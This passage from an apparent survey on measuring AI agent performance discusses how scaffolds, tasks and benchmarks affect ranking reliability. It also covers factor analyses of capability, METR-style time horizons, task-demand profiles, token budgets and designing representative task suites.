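Scores also vary by task, because some tasks are harder for all agents, some suit a particular model, and some suit a particular scaffold. The *residual* is the variation these effects leave unexplained, including chance variation in a single run. The theory measures each source by its *variance*, the average squared size of its effects. In the table above, the model effects have a variance of about 31 and the interactions about 91, though chance contributes to both.

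### Signal for one claim and noise for another

A company that plans to run Claude in OpenHands needs to know how that agent performs, so its measurement should include the 9.5-point benefit from the pairing. For someone comparing models across scaffolds in general, the same 9.5 points are an error, because they will disappear or reverse in other scaffolds.

The scaffold effect doesn't distort a comparison of models as long as every model runs in the same scaffolds. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites results on a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified in which replacing a specialized scaffold with a general one lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 68% to 34% and GPT-5 from 46% to 12%. Both lost 34 points, so Sonnet's lead stayed at 22. The choice of scaffold does, however, determine the answer to questions about the level of a score, such as whether Sonnet can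 solve half of the tasks.

*Reliability* is the share of the variation in scores that comes from the differences one wants to measure. For ranking models within one benchmark, with t tasks and s scaffolds, it is

R = V(M) / [V(M) + V(MT)/t + V(MS)/s + V(E)/(t × s)]

V(M) is the variance between models, V(MT) the model-by-task variance, V(MS) the model-by-scaffold variance and V(E) the residual variance. Averaging over more tasks shrinks the model-by-task term, but only averaging over more scaffolds shrinks the model-by-scaffold term. The variances are on the log-odds scale of the Rasch model from the first section, where the residual is fixed at 3.29 (π²/3).

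If the first three variances are each 1, two scaffolds and 50 tasks give 1 / (1 + 0.02 + 0.5 + 0.033) = 0.64.

| Scaffolds | Tasks | Runs per model | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 100 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 100 | 200 | 0.66 |
| 2 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 0.67 |
| 4 | 25 | 100 | 0.76 |
| 4 | 50 | 200 | 0.78 |

With two scaffolds, reliability cannot exceed 0.67, however many tasks are added. Four scaffolds with 25 tasks raise it above 0.67 with the same number of runs as the original design. If abilities and errors are normally distributed, a reliability of 0.64 means that the observed order of two randomly chosen models is correct about 80% of the time.

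When we rank agents instead of models, V(MS) and the variance between scaffolds count as signal and move into the numerator, and only the task-related terms remain as noise. If the scaffold and task-by-scaffold variances are also 1, the reliability with 50 tasks is 3 / (3 + 5.29/50) = 0.97, compared with 0.64 for models from the same runs.

Reliability also depends on how much the models differ. If their abilities are half as spread out, V(M) falls from 1 to 0.25 and the reliability of the original design drops from 0.64 to 0.31, although the benchmark is unchanged. A benchmark that can rank a mix of old and new models may therefore fail to rank the best current ones.

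### How often scaffolds reorder models

Li and colleagues examined recordings of the runs to see why some models suit some scaffolds. OpenHands ends a run when the agent keeps repeating the same failing action. This ended 55 runs, 48 of them because the model Kimi K3 kept sending an edit command without the required content. PI has no default time limit on commands, and 34 of its runs hung on a command that never finished. GPT-6 Astra sets its own time limits on most commands, which may be one reason it did well in PI.

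The best scaffold for a model can also change with the tasks. Of the five models, only Kimi K3 scored highest in the same scaffold, openJiuwen, on all three benchmarks. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, found an even stronger dependence on tasks when they compared single agents with four kinds of agent team, using the same tools, prompts and computing budget. In relative terms, a team with a central coordinator scored 81% higher than a single agent on financial analysis. A team whose members worked independently scored 70% lower than a single agent on a planning game.

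Some other tests found much smaller differences. When Vats and Golev changed the scaffold around the same model, its pass rate changed by zero to eight points, and only the largest change was clearly distinguishable from zero. But token use per solved task differed by up to 40 times. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), changing the scaffold changed GPT-4o's score by up to four of 15 customer-service tasks, but single-trial scores varied by about two tasks by chance.

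Reversals in how models rank are harder to establish than changes in one model's score. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested how well four models followed banking rules. Qwen3.8 Flash Next complied most often when a reviewer checked its answers and least often when it had to search for the policy. But the evidence for an interaction between models and scaffolds was only suggestive (p = 0.07). *When Agents Fail* (2026) also reports reversals, but its three main models all came about equally close to their best observed results with the OpenCode scaffold. OpenCode may therefore be a reasonable common setting for comparing them.

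### The reliability of nine agent benchmarks

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) gives the most extensive estimate of these effects. It analyses 29,923 runs from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a Princeton project introduced in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025). The runs cover 54 models (counting each level of reasoning effort as a separate model), 13 scaffolds and 1,117 tasks from nine benchmarks.

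The data have many gaps. Each benchmark has only two or three scaffolds, 11 of the 13 scaffolds appear on only one benchmark each, and only nine models have results on all nine benchmarks. Hardy and colleagues therefore used a Bayesian model, which combines the data with mild starting assumptions and gives a range of plausible values for each variance. The table shows the median estimates.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Reliability for agents | Reliability for models | For models, with unlimited tasks |
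|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard | 45 | 0.972 | 0.841 | 0.892 |
| SciCode | 65 | 0.975 | 0.811 | 0.840 |
| ScienceAgentBench | 102 | 0.987 | 0.628 | 0.683 |
| tau-bench Airline | 50 | 0.944 | 0.572 | 0.669 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 | 0.993 | 0.543 | 0.552 |
| USACO | 307 | 0.994 | 0.375 | 0.377 |
| GAIA | 165 | 0.990 | 0.318 | 0.325 |
| AssistantBench | 33 | 0.935 | 0.182 | 0.210 |
| Online-Mind2Web | 300 | 0.974 | 0.148 | 0.153 |

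The reliability of the rankings is high for fixed agents on every benchmark, from 0.935 to 0.994, but ranges from 0.148 to 0.841 for the underlying models. Under the same normality assumptions as before, the observed order of two random models would be right about 87% of the time on CORE-Bench Hard and about 63% of the time on Online-Mind2Web, compared with 50% for guessing. Agents reproduce the results of scientific papers on CORE-Bench Hard and carry out tasks on live websites on Online-Mind2Web.

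More tasks would help very little. The largest gain from adding an unlimited number of similar tasks would be 0.097, on tau-bench Airline. USACO and Online-Mind2Web have the most tasks but are among the least reliable for ranking models.

Hardy and colleagues also estimated how closely the models' results under two scaffolds would agree if both used the same tasks, where 1 is perfect agreement. The example with 50 tasks and variances of 1 gives 0.49. Their estimates run from 0.151 on Online-Mind2Web to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard, but they are imprecise because there were so few scaffolds. The 95% interval for Online-Mind2Web runs from 0.004 to 0.577. Scaffolds also affected which tasks an agent solved. The analysis puts the probability that success on individual tasks varied more with the scaffold than with the model at 84%, so two scaffolds with similar scores may be good at different tasks.

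Some rows of the table are less trustworthy than others. On USACO, a set of programming-contest problems, only one of the 13 models ran in both scaffolds, so there is very little evidence about the model-by-scaffold variance. On SciCode, every model solved less than 10% of the tasks. The log-odds scale spreads out such low scores and gives a higher reliability than percentages would. Kapoor and colleagues had excluded one tau-bench scaffold because of leaked data, but Hardy and colleagues list it among theirs. Most of the benchmarks pair a general scaffold with a specialized one, and the models' results might agree more closely across two similar scaffolds.

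Reliability estimates can themselves be uncertain. In a smaller analysis of safety benchmarks, *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) estimates a reliability of 0.25 for ranking models across four scaffolds and four benchmarks, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.88. Interactions between models and benchmarks accounted for 59% of the variance. Using 12 benchmarks and eight scaffolds would raise the estimate only to 0.51.

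A benchmark can rank models reliably even when their absolute scores are unreliable. For absolute scores, the variances between tasks, between scaffolds and between task–scaffold pairings also count as noise. If each of these variances is 1, the reliability in the earlier example drops from 0.64 to 0.48. Hardy and colleagues found that absolute scores were less reliable than rankings on all nine benchmarks, with reliability close to zero on several, and concluded that the data can't support reliable absolute scores for models. Claims that a model has passed a fixed capability threshold need reliable absolute scores.

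### Spreading tasks over several benchmarks

When the claim is about agent work in general, a model's particular strength on one benchmark also counts as noise. The formula then includes more terms, for interactions with benchmarks, and these terms shrink as the number of benchmarks grows. Hardy and colleagues estimate that one benchmark would rank models with a reliability of about 0.44, and that spreading the same number of tasks over all nine benchmarks would raise this to 0.75.

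On the log-odds scale, they estimate the variance between models at about 0.61, the model-by-benchmark variance at 0.27, the model-by-scaffold variance at 0.13 and the three-way interaction at 0.30. With one scaffold and unlimited tasks, the reliability for one benchmark is 0.61 / (0.61 + 0.27 + 0.13 + 0.30), or about 0.46. Averaging over nine benchmarks divides the model-by-benchmark and three-way variances by nine, which raises the reliability to 0.76. Using two scaffolds on each benchmark would raise it to about 0.84.

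This makes a broad evaluation cheaper than a deep one. Running the full set of tasks costs more than $47,000, but Hardy and colleagues project that about 14 tasks from each benchmark would give a reliability of 0.71 for $8,144. When they ranked the models on random samples of 15 tasks per benchmark, the average Spearman correlation with the full ranking was 0.93, and the same model came first in 83% of the samples.

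The added benchmarks have to distinguish well between models. Removing CORE-Bench Hard reduced overall reliability more than removing any other benchmark did. A separate analysis of the Harbor Index, which contains 82 difficult tasks from 29 benchmarks, also supported using a broad range of benchmarks, though the index includes only a few tasks from each.

### The best case for a single number

The model effect from the pooled analysis is a single number per model, and it predicted results on other benchmarks quite well. Hardy and colleagues compared it with rankings on four outside benchmarks, after removing from their own data the two benchmarks that overlapped with those four. The table gives the Kendall correlations for the model effect and for the plain mean of each model's scores.

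| Outside benchmark | Models | Plain mean | Pooled model effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL v4 | 7 | 0.429 | 0.714 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 7 | 0.524 | 0.810 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 20 | 0.565 | 0.765 |
| tau2-bench | 6 | 0.333 | 0.867 |
| Average | | 0.463 | 0.789 |

An average of 0.789 means the two rankings put about 89% of pairs in the same order, compared with 73% for the plain mean. The plain mean probably does worse because models attempted different benchmarks in different scaffolds, and a model with easier ones gets a higher mean. The pooled analysis adjusts for this. It did better on all four benchmarks, but with so few models, none of the four differences is statistically clear on its own. Across 52 results combined from all the outside leaderboards, the correlation was 0.63 for the pooled analysis and 0.43 for the plain mean.

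This is good evidence that models differ in something that carries over from one kind of agent work to another. If each benchmark depended on an unrelated skill, no single number could have predicted all four rankings. Indexes that combine many benchmarks into one capability scale rely on such a shared component.

The result doesn't show that ability is one-dimensional. The comparison was between two single numbers, so it didn't test whether two or three numbers together would have predicted better. In the pooled analysis, the model-by-benchmark variance was almost half as large as the variance between models. Separate abilities can also produce a shared component if they improve together. If each new generation of models were better than the last at both coding and web browsing, but the two skills were unrelated within a generation, a single number would rank models from different generations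 well but wouldn't show which of two models from the same generation is the better coder.

Psychologists have a similar dispute about human intelligence. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, distinguishes the statistical fact that scores on different tests are correlated from the theory that one underlying capacity causes the correlation. Overlapping skills can also cause it, as can shared training data in the case of language models.

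### How many abilities benchmarks measure

*Factor analysis* tests whether a few unobserved quantities, called factors, can explain why scores on different benchmarks rise and fall together. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, compared six possible factor structures using more than 4,000 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard. These were language models answering questions, not agents. Neither a single factor nor six unrelated factors, one for each benchmark, fit well enough. The researchers preferred one strong general factor plus a smaller specific factor for each benchmark.

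The general factor gave nearly the same overall ranking as the leaderboard, with a Spearman correlation of 0.86, but only one of the models in the leaderboard's top 1% was also in the top 1% on the general factor. About 90% of those models were still in its top 10%. The specific factors can also conflict. After adjusting for general ability, *AI Cartography* links some training practices to better instruction-following but worse results on MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories. Averaging the two benchmarks would partly hide both changes.

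*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analysed 12 benchmarks on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, including four that cover professional or agentic work: GDPval, Terminal-Bench and two versions of tau-bench. Zhu applied a standard statistical rule to the 96 model configurations with complete results and found only one factor. When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, the first accounted for 74.5% of the variation that the benchmarks share.

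Zhu also predicted each of the four work benchmarks from the other 11. A single average explained 77% of the variance in the missing scores, and three factors explained 81%. The improvement was statistically clear for linear methods, but decision-tree methods, which were less accurate overall, predicted better with the single average. The three factors also improved predictions for the other eight benchmarks, so this gain isn't evidence of a separate ability for professional work.

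The benchmarks in Zhu's data agree much more closely than those on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. The average Spearman correlation in Zhu's data is 0.79, while the average Kendall correlation between pairs of the leaderboard's nine agent benchmarks is only about 0.22, and four of the 36 pairs are negative. Kendall values tend to be lower than Spearman values, but not by nearly that much. One likely reason for the gap is that Artificial Analysis runs every model in the same set-up, while the Holistic Agent Leaderboard mixes scaffolds.

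The number of factors depends on the method and on the choice of benchmarks. Zhu cites earlier studies of language models that found one, three and eight factors. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor explained 75% of the variance in ten common benchmarks. In *A Statistical Audit of Physical AI Benchmark Redundancy* (2026), the main component explained only 55% of the variance in 12 benchmarks meant to test understanding of the physical world.

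Much of the general factor may reflect progress over time. In Zhu's data, a model's release date explained about half of the variance in the first factor. Adjusting all the scores for release date lowered that factor's share from 74.5% to 59.6%, though the uncertainty is large enough that there may be no drop. Krakauer found that the main component explained 92% of the variance among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 64% among four released after reasoning models arrived in September 2024. Four models are too few to establish a trend. If the drop after adjusting for release date is real, a single number is least informative for a buyer choosing between models released at about the same time.

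## Scores by task type, task length and budget

A buyer choosing between two models released around the same time needs to know how often each one succeeds at the work the buyer wants done. Evaluators can report success rates by domain, plot success against task length or computing budget, or build a profile that compares what tasks demand with what an agent can do.

### Success by domain

Reporting scores by domain requires only a domain label for each task and the result of each attempt. The score for a domain is the number of tasks solved divided by the number attempted. Most suites have too few tasks per domain for these scores to be reliable.

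Suppose an agent solves 12 of 20 legal tasks, or 60%. If those tasks are a random sample of legal work, the 95% interval for its true success rate is 39% to 78% (using Wilson's formula for a proportion). With 60 successes in 100 tasks, the interval is still 50% to 69%. If two agents are each tested on their own 20 tasks, the margin of error for the difference between their scores is about 30 points either way. Chance can also make an agent look much better in some domains than in others. An agent with a true success rate of 60% in each of ten domains will, on average, show a gap of about 34 points between its best and worst domain scores if each domain has 20 tasks.

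*Partial pooling* reduces this noise by moving each cell towards the agent's average over all domains. In its simplest form, the new estimate is

w × (cell's success rate) + (1 − w) × (average success rate), where w = V / (V + s²)

V is the variance of the true success rates between domains, and s² is the variance that chance adds to one cell. Suppose the average is 50% and the observed rates have a standard deviation of 15 points, which is a variance of 0.0225. With 20 tasks per cell, chance contributes about 0.25 / 20 = 0.0125. That leaves 0.01 for V, so w is 0.01 / 0.0225, or 0.44. An observed rate of 75% moves to 61%, and one of 30% moves to 41%. The margin of error falls from about 22 points to 15. With 100 tasks per cell and the same V, w would be 0.8, and the rate of 75% would move only to 70%.

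The method estimates V from the same few cells, so with five or six domains V is uncertain too. Hierarchical Bayesian models include this uncertainty in the final intervals. HiBayES, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), applies them to language model evaluations. Partial pooling also assumes that nobody knows beforehand which domains will be unusual. If an agent succeeds only 5% of the time in one dangerous domain and about 50% elsewhere, the calculation above would give an estimate of about 30% for that domain, so a safety tester should keep such a domain out of the pool.

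Adding more tasks to each cell would not make a vague label like "reasoning" more precise. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, list four benchmarks that supposedly test reasoning. A 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen scored 90.5%, 61.8%, 59.1% and 13.3% on them. The 61.8% and the 13.3% come from the easy and hard halves of the same mathematics benchmark, OlymMATH. A "reasoning" score could therefore be almost any number, depending on how difficult the tasks are.

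### Success by task length

The time a person needs to complete a task is a rough measure of its difficulty. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the nonprofit METR explains how it uses this measure to calculate an agent's *time horizon*. The 50% time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which the agent's predicted success rate is 50%.

For most tasks, METR pays professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity to do the work, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. For the others it relies on estimates. An agent then attempts each task six times. A fitting program finds the horizon h and the slope k for which this curve best matches the results:

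P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−k(log₂h − log₂t))

Here t is the human time for the task. This is an item response model that uses the logarithm of human time as the task's difficulty instead of fitting the difficulty separately. The slope determines how fast the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (METR, 2025) reports an average slope of about 0.6 on METR's original suite, so each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of success by about 0.55.

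An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours and a slope of 0.6 has a predicted success rate of 77% on half-hour tasks, 50% on two-hour tasks and 23% on eight-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon, the task length at which its predicted success rate is 80%, is 24 minutes. Real agents show similar gaps. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, as tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform*, a series of forum posts.

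The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long an agent can work on its own. Agents usually finish the tasks they solve several times faster than people do. The 50% success rate at the horizon is an average across tasks. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people who were new to the project, as a freelance contractor would be, and an experienced employee would often be faster. Most of the tasks also have clear instructions and automatic grading, and agents did worse on messier ones. An eight-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that an agent can do an employee's daily work.

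The formula gives a horizon for any success rate, but the data support only some of these horizons. For the agent above, the 99% horizon would be 36 seconds. METR estimates that measuring it properly would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. Even the 80% horizon depends partly on results for long tasks, because one slope has to fit both ends of the curve. If an agent gets better at very long tasks, the fitted curve becomes flatter, and the 80% horizon can fall even though the agent does as well as before on short tasks.

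### How precise a time horizon is

Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The interval is wide because few tasks were near the agent's limit. *How to game the METR plot* points out that in 2025 the best models had horizons between one and four hours, a range that contained just 14 tasks. METR has since enlarged the suite, but in May 2026 it warned that measurements above 16 hours were still unreliable.

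The trend in time horizons is much more reliable than any single horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the horizons while allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that affects all task lengths equally does not change the doubling time, because it multiplies every horizon by the same amount, but an error that grew with task length would. ErnestScribbler could not test whether stronger people had attempted the harder tasks, which could cause such an error.

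METR also assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped this assumption and fitted a flexible curve to 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Difficulty rose steadily with length over most of the range but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. The flexible model also predicted held-out results better.

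### Horizons in other domains

An agent's horizon on software can differ greatly from its horizon on other work. In 2025, METR applied the method to nine existing benchmarks. The best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes on software, science questions and mathematics contests. Their horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer through its screen or a web browser. These shorter horizons were growing about as fast, so computer use was roughly two years behind. The horizon for self-driving grew much more slowly, doubling about every 20 months.

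These comparisons are less exact than the main measurements because only an overall score is available for many benchmarks. That score can't determine both a horizon and a slope, so METR assumed a slope of 0.6 for them. A short horizon can also have a simple cause, such as poor mouse control. The researchers who built OSWorld, a computer-use benchmark, traced 75% of the failures they examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. Better mouse control might lengthen the computer-use horizon a great deal without any improvement in planning.

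On some benchmarks, task length barely predicts success. Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 81.7% of questions about videos shorter than two minutes and 67.4% of questions about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that trend gives a time horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, but only because a longer video doesn't make a question much harder. METR leaves out a benchmark if the slope relating length to success is below 0.25 for most models, and suggests reporting plain percentages instead. Similarly, on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, a job's price had no significant relation to whether the model o1 succeeded.

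METR published its newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November 2026. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Models did worse on work that requires judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Being able to finish week-long tasks with checkable results evidently doesn't mean a model can do all work of that length.

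### Task demands and agent abilities

Two tasks of equal length can be hard for different reasons, since one may require specialist knowledge and the other a long chain of logic. Zhou and colleagues rate each question on 18 scales, most of which run from 0 for no demand to 5 or more. Eleven cover general capabilities such as logical reasoning, five cover areas of knowledge, and two record how unusual the question is and how much time it takes. A nineteenth number gives the chance that a guess would be wrong. GPT-4o applied written rubrics for these scales to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. Agreement between its ratings and the consensus of five people averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 usually counts as good.

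The analyst can then find a model's ability on each scale. For natural science, for example, the analyst sorts the questions by how much of that knowledge they demand and leaves out any with a higher demand on another scale. The model's ability is the level at which a logistic curve fitted to its success rates reaches 50%. In the preprint with the same title, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) give the example of Llama 3.1 405B, which answered 62% of the selected natural-science questions and had an ability of 4.3. Adding many copies of the level-5 questions would push its average below 40% but leave its ability at 4.3, because the success rate at each level would stay the same. Unlike abilities in the earlier item response models, this ability also doesn't depend on which other models are in the data.

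Comparing a model's abilities with a task's demands can explain results that look contradictory. The Qwen model with such varied reasoning scores had abilities of 4.5, 4.3 and 4.2 in quantitative, logical and inductive reasoning. A typical question in GSM8K, the benchmark where it scored 90.5%, has demands of 2, 1 and 0 on those scales. Typical demands in the hard half of OlymMATH are about 4, and some reach 5.

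The demand ratings also show when a benchmark's name is misleading. Zhou and colleagues expected a good benchmark to include a wide range of demands on the abilities it is supposed to test, and low demands on all others. None of the 20 benchmarks met both criteria. MedCalcBench, a test of medical calculation, depended largely on whether a model could find the right details in a long patient record.

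The profiles are less certain at the top of the scale. The battery has few very hard questions, so the researchers fix the end of each curve by adding an artificial point with zero success at level 20 and giving it half the total weight. Ability estimates near or above 5 therefore depend partly on this choice. The researchers also caution that the curves for understanding other people's minds are based on only about 300 questions. More importantly for agents, the study tested 15 language models on text questions, and its scales don't cover navigation or tool use.

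### Predicting the result of a single task

If demands explain success, they should predict it on tasks the model has not attempted. Zhou and colleagues trained a separate predictor for each model, using only the 19 numbers for each question. They scored each predictor by its *AUC*, the probability that a randomly chosen success receives a higher prediction than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and so does using the model's average score as the prediction for every question.

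The AUC was 0.84 on held-out questions, 0.81 on kinds of task missing from the training data, and 0.75 on new benchmarks. A language model fine-tuned on the text of the questions did equally well on held-out questions but reached only 0.79 on new kinds of task, and its AUC dropped more on new benchmarks. The demand-based probabilities were also close to the observed success rates, differing on average by about one point for held-out questions and four points for new benchmarks.

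Ge and colleagues made similar predictions for coding agents. They fitted the one-parameter model to past results, then trained a linear formula to predict each task's difficulty from its description, the existing code, the reference solution and the tests. A language model converted this material into numbers, partly by grading 15 features such as how easy a solution is to verify. They treated an agent's ability as the sum of its language model's ability and its scaffold's ability, which makes it possible to predict results for a new pairing of a known model and a known scaffold.

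The table gives the AUC for each kind of held-out data. The baseline uses only average success rates. The upper bound comes from an item response model that had access to the held-out results.

| Held out | Benchmark | Baseline | Prediction | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | SWE-bench Verified | 0.718 | 0.841 | 0.945 |
| Tasks | SWE-bench Pro | 0.656 | 0.763 | 0.918 |
| Tasks | GSO | 0.718 | 0.787 | 0.916 |
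| Tasks | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.732 | 0.792 | 0.932 |
| Agents | SWE-bench Verified | 0.852 | 0.930 | 0.949 |
| Agents | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.839 | 0.923 | 0.935 |
| Whole benchmark | SWE-bench Pro | 0.571 | 0.674 | 0.913 |
| Whole benchmark | GSO | 0.637 | 0.719 | 0.912 |

Predictions for new agents come close to the upper bound, but those for a new benchmark are only rough. Task difficulty appears harder to predict than agent ability, at least when the model and the scaffold each have earlier results. These figures aren't comparable with those of Zhou and colleagues, because Ge and colleagues pool the results of many agents. Pooling lets a predictor benefit from differences in the agents' general ability, so their baseline is well above 0.5.

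Some of the accuracy comes from information that a user would not have. On SWE-bench Verified, grading the description alone gave an AUC of 0.786, and adding the code, tests and solution raised it to 0.845. A benchmark designer has all of this material, but a company with an unsolved bug has the description and the code but no solution. On Terminal-Bench, the extra material raised the AUC only from 0.789 to 0.799.

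Adding the two abilities also assumes that a scaffold helps every model equally, which conflicts with the reversals in the previous section. Even so, Ge and colleagues found that the sum predicted individual results almost as well as a separate ability for each agent. They warn that this may stop being true as developers train models together with specialised scaffolds. In adaptive testing, the sum can also serve as a starting estimate of a new agent's ability.

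### Success by token budget

In all these methods, an agent's success rate depends on how much computing it may use. Evaluators usually set this limit in *tokens*, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. An agent that runs out of tokens fails the task, even if it would have finished with more.

To draw a curve of success against budget, the evaluator sets a high token limit and records how many tokens each run had used when it first succeeded. Suppose four of five runs succeed, after 0.4 million, 2 million, 6 million and 20 million tokens, and the fifth never does. The success rate is then 20% with a budget of 1 million tokens, 40% with 5 million, 60% with 10 million and 80% with 50 million. One set of runs gives the whole curve, assuming the agents would have worked the same way under a lower limit.

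McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured how scores change with budget at AISI, using up to 12 models and seven benchmarks, in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. Each model had five runs per task and could submit many answers in each run. The table shows the average gain on five benchmarks when the budget rose from the top of the range that published tests typically use.

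| Benchmark | Subject | Typical budget (tokens) | Raised budget | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | Mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Command-line work | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-bench Pro | Software repair | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

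The gains on the two software benchmarks are small partly because their budgets were already large. That doesn't explain HealthBench, where 600 times as many tokens brought almost no gain. The FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems, and the gain varied widely between models.

Extra tokens matter most for long tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (July 2026) compared the time humans need with the fewest tokens any agent needed on 211 software tasks and 78 cybersecurity tasks. Tasks that take humans ten times as long needed about five to ten times as many tokens, with considerable variation. A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first and shortens the measured time horizon. No model completed one simulated network attack, which would take an expert about 20 hours, with a budget below 30 million tokens.

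Newer models gain more from a larger budget than older ones, so the budget also affects the measured gap between them. On AISI's cybersecurity tasks, the best models had an 80% horizon of about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. Among models released over the previous year, the trend in horizons was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. An evaluator who kept the old limit would have underestimated both how capable the models were and how fast they were improving. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models in the main experiment, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, stopped improving at smaller budgets, while later models generally kept gaining.

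McFadyen and colleagues analysed six benchmarks to find out why the newer models did better. On all six, newer models solved more tasks in at least two runs. On five, they also succeeded more consistently on tasks they could solve, but they used clearly fewer tokens on only four. AISI also reports that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite.

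McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing model generations at matched budgets over a wide range. A buyer needs the scores at the budget they would pay for, while someone assessing what a well-funded attacker could do needs the scores at the upper end. Those are expensive to measure, and if scores are still rising at the largest budget tested, they give only a lower bound on what the agent can do.

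The scoring method can make extra computing look more useful than it is. A run counted as a success if any of its answers was correct, even if the model later replaced that answer with a wrong one, so the success rate could never fall as the budget grew. Scoring only the first or the last answer lowered success rates on most of the benchmarks. Telling the model whether each answer was right also raised scores. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated answers added 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 without it. A user who can't check answers will see less benefit from a large budget than these curves suggest.

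### Whether so many scores are useful

Ten domains, three ranges of task length and three budgets give 90 scores per agent. Few buyers would know what to do with them, and a developer could publish only the flattering ones. If two agents are equally good on all 90 and are compared on each score independently with a 95% interval, each developer has about a 90% chance of finding at least one score where its agent clearly leads. The real chance is lower because the scores share tasks and runs, but still far above the 2.5% for a single comparison chosen in advance.

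Newsroom America reports that, according to MIT Technology Review, readers often misinterpreted METR's time horizon chart because its measures were complex. The time horizon is a simple conditional measure that reduces a whole curve to one number, so publishing fewer numbers does not by itself prevent misunderstanding.

A single score also leaves room for selection, because someone has to choose the budget, the scaffold and the tasks. For example, the gain from a larger budget depends on the starting point. AISI reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on two software benchmarks by about 25%, but measured from the top of the typical range, the gain on Terminal-Bench was 1.3 points. Both figures are correct, but only the full curve shows that they agree. The best protection against selective reporting is to fix the categories before the test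 and publish every cell along with the results of individual tasks. Partial pooling also helps, because it shrinks the estimates for cells that scored high by luck, which a developer would most like to advertise.

A buyer doesn't have to read all 90 scores either, because the budget rules out most of them and the rest can be averaged using the target mix as weights. Suppose half of a firm's tasks take a person 30 minutes, 30% take two hours and 20% take eight hours. For the agent with the two-hour horizon, the expected success rate is 0.5 × 77% + 0.3 × 50% + 0.2 × 23%, or about 58%. This is also a single number, but it is weighted by the firm's own mix of tasks. Zhou and colleagues also suggest using predictions for individual tasks to send each one to the model most likely to solve it, and to hold back those that every model would probably fail.

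These replies assume there are enough tasks to fill the cells. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66 tasks, or about two for each combination of ten domains and three lengths. With a suite of that size, it is more honest to report one curve of success against budget for all tasks, and to publish the individual results so that others can combine them with other data.

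## Building a task suite that represents real work

Reweighting a suite can correct its proportions, but it can't add work that the suite leaves out. Errors can enter at every step of building a suite that represents real work, from defining a population of tasks, finding a list of that work and drawing tasks from it to building an environment for each task, writing graders and setting weights.

### Defining the work and finding a list

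"Office work" is too vague to sample from. A usable definition specifies whose work it is, in which country and year, and whether a long project counts as one task or many. *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) suggests also distinguishing tasks by whether the agent's responsibility ends when it delivers a result and by how much it has to find out for itself. For example, answering a customer's email and following the complaint until someone resolves it are different tasks, even if both come from the same help desk.

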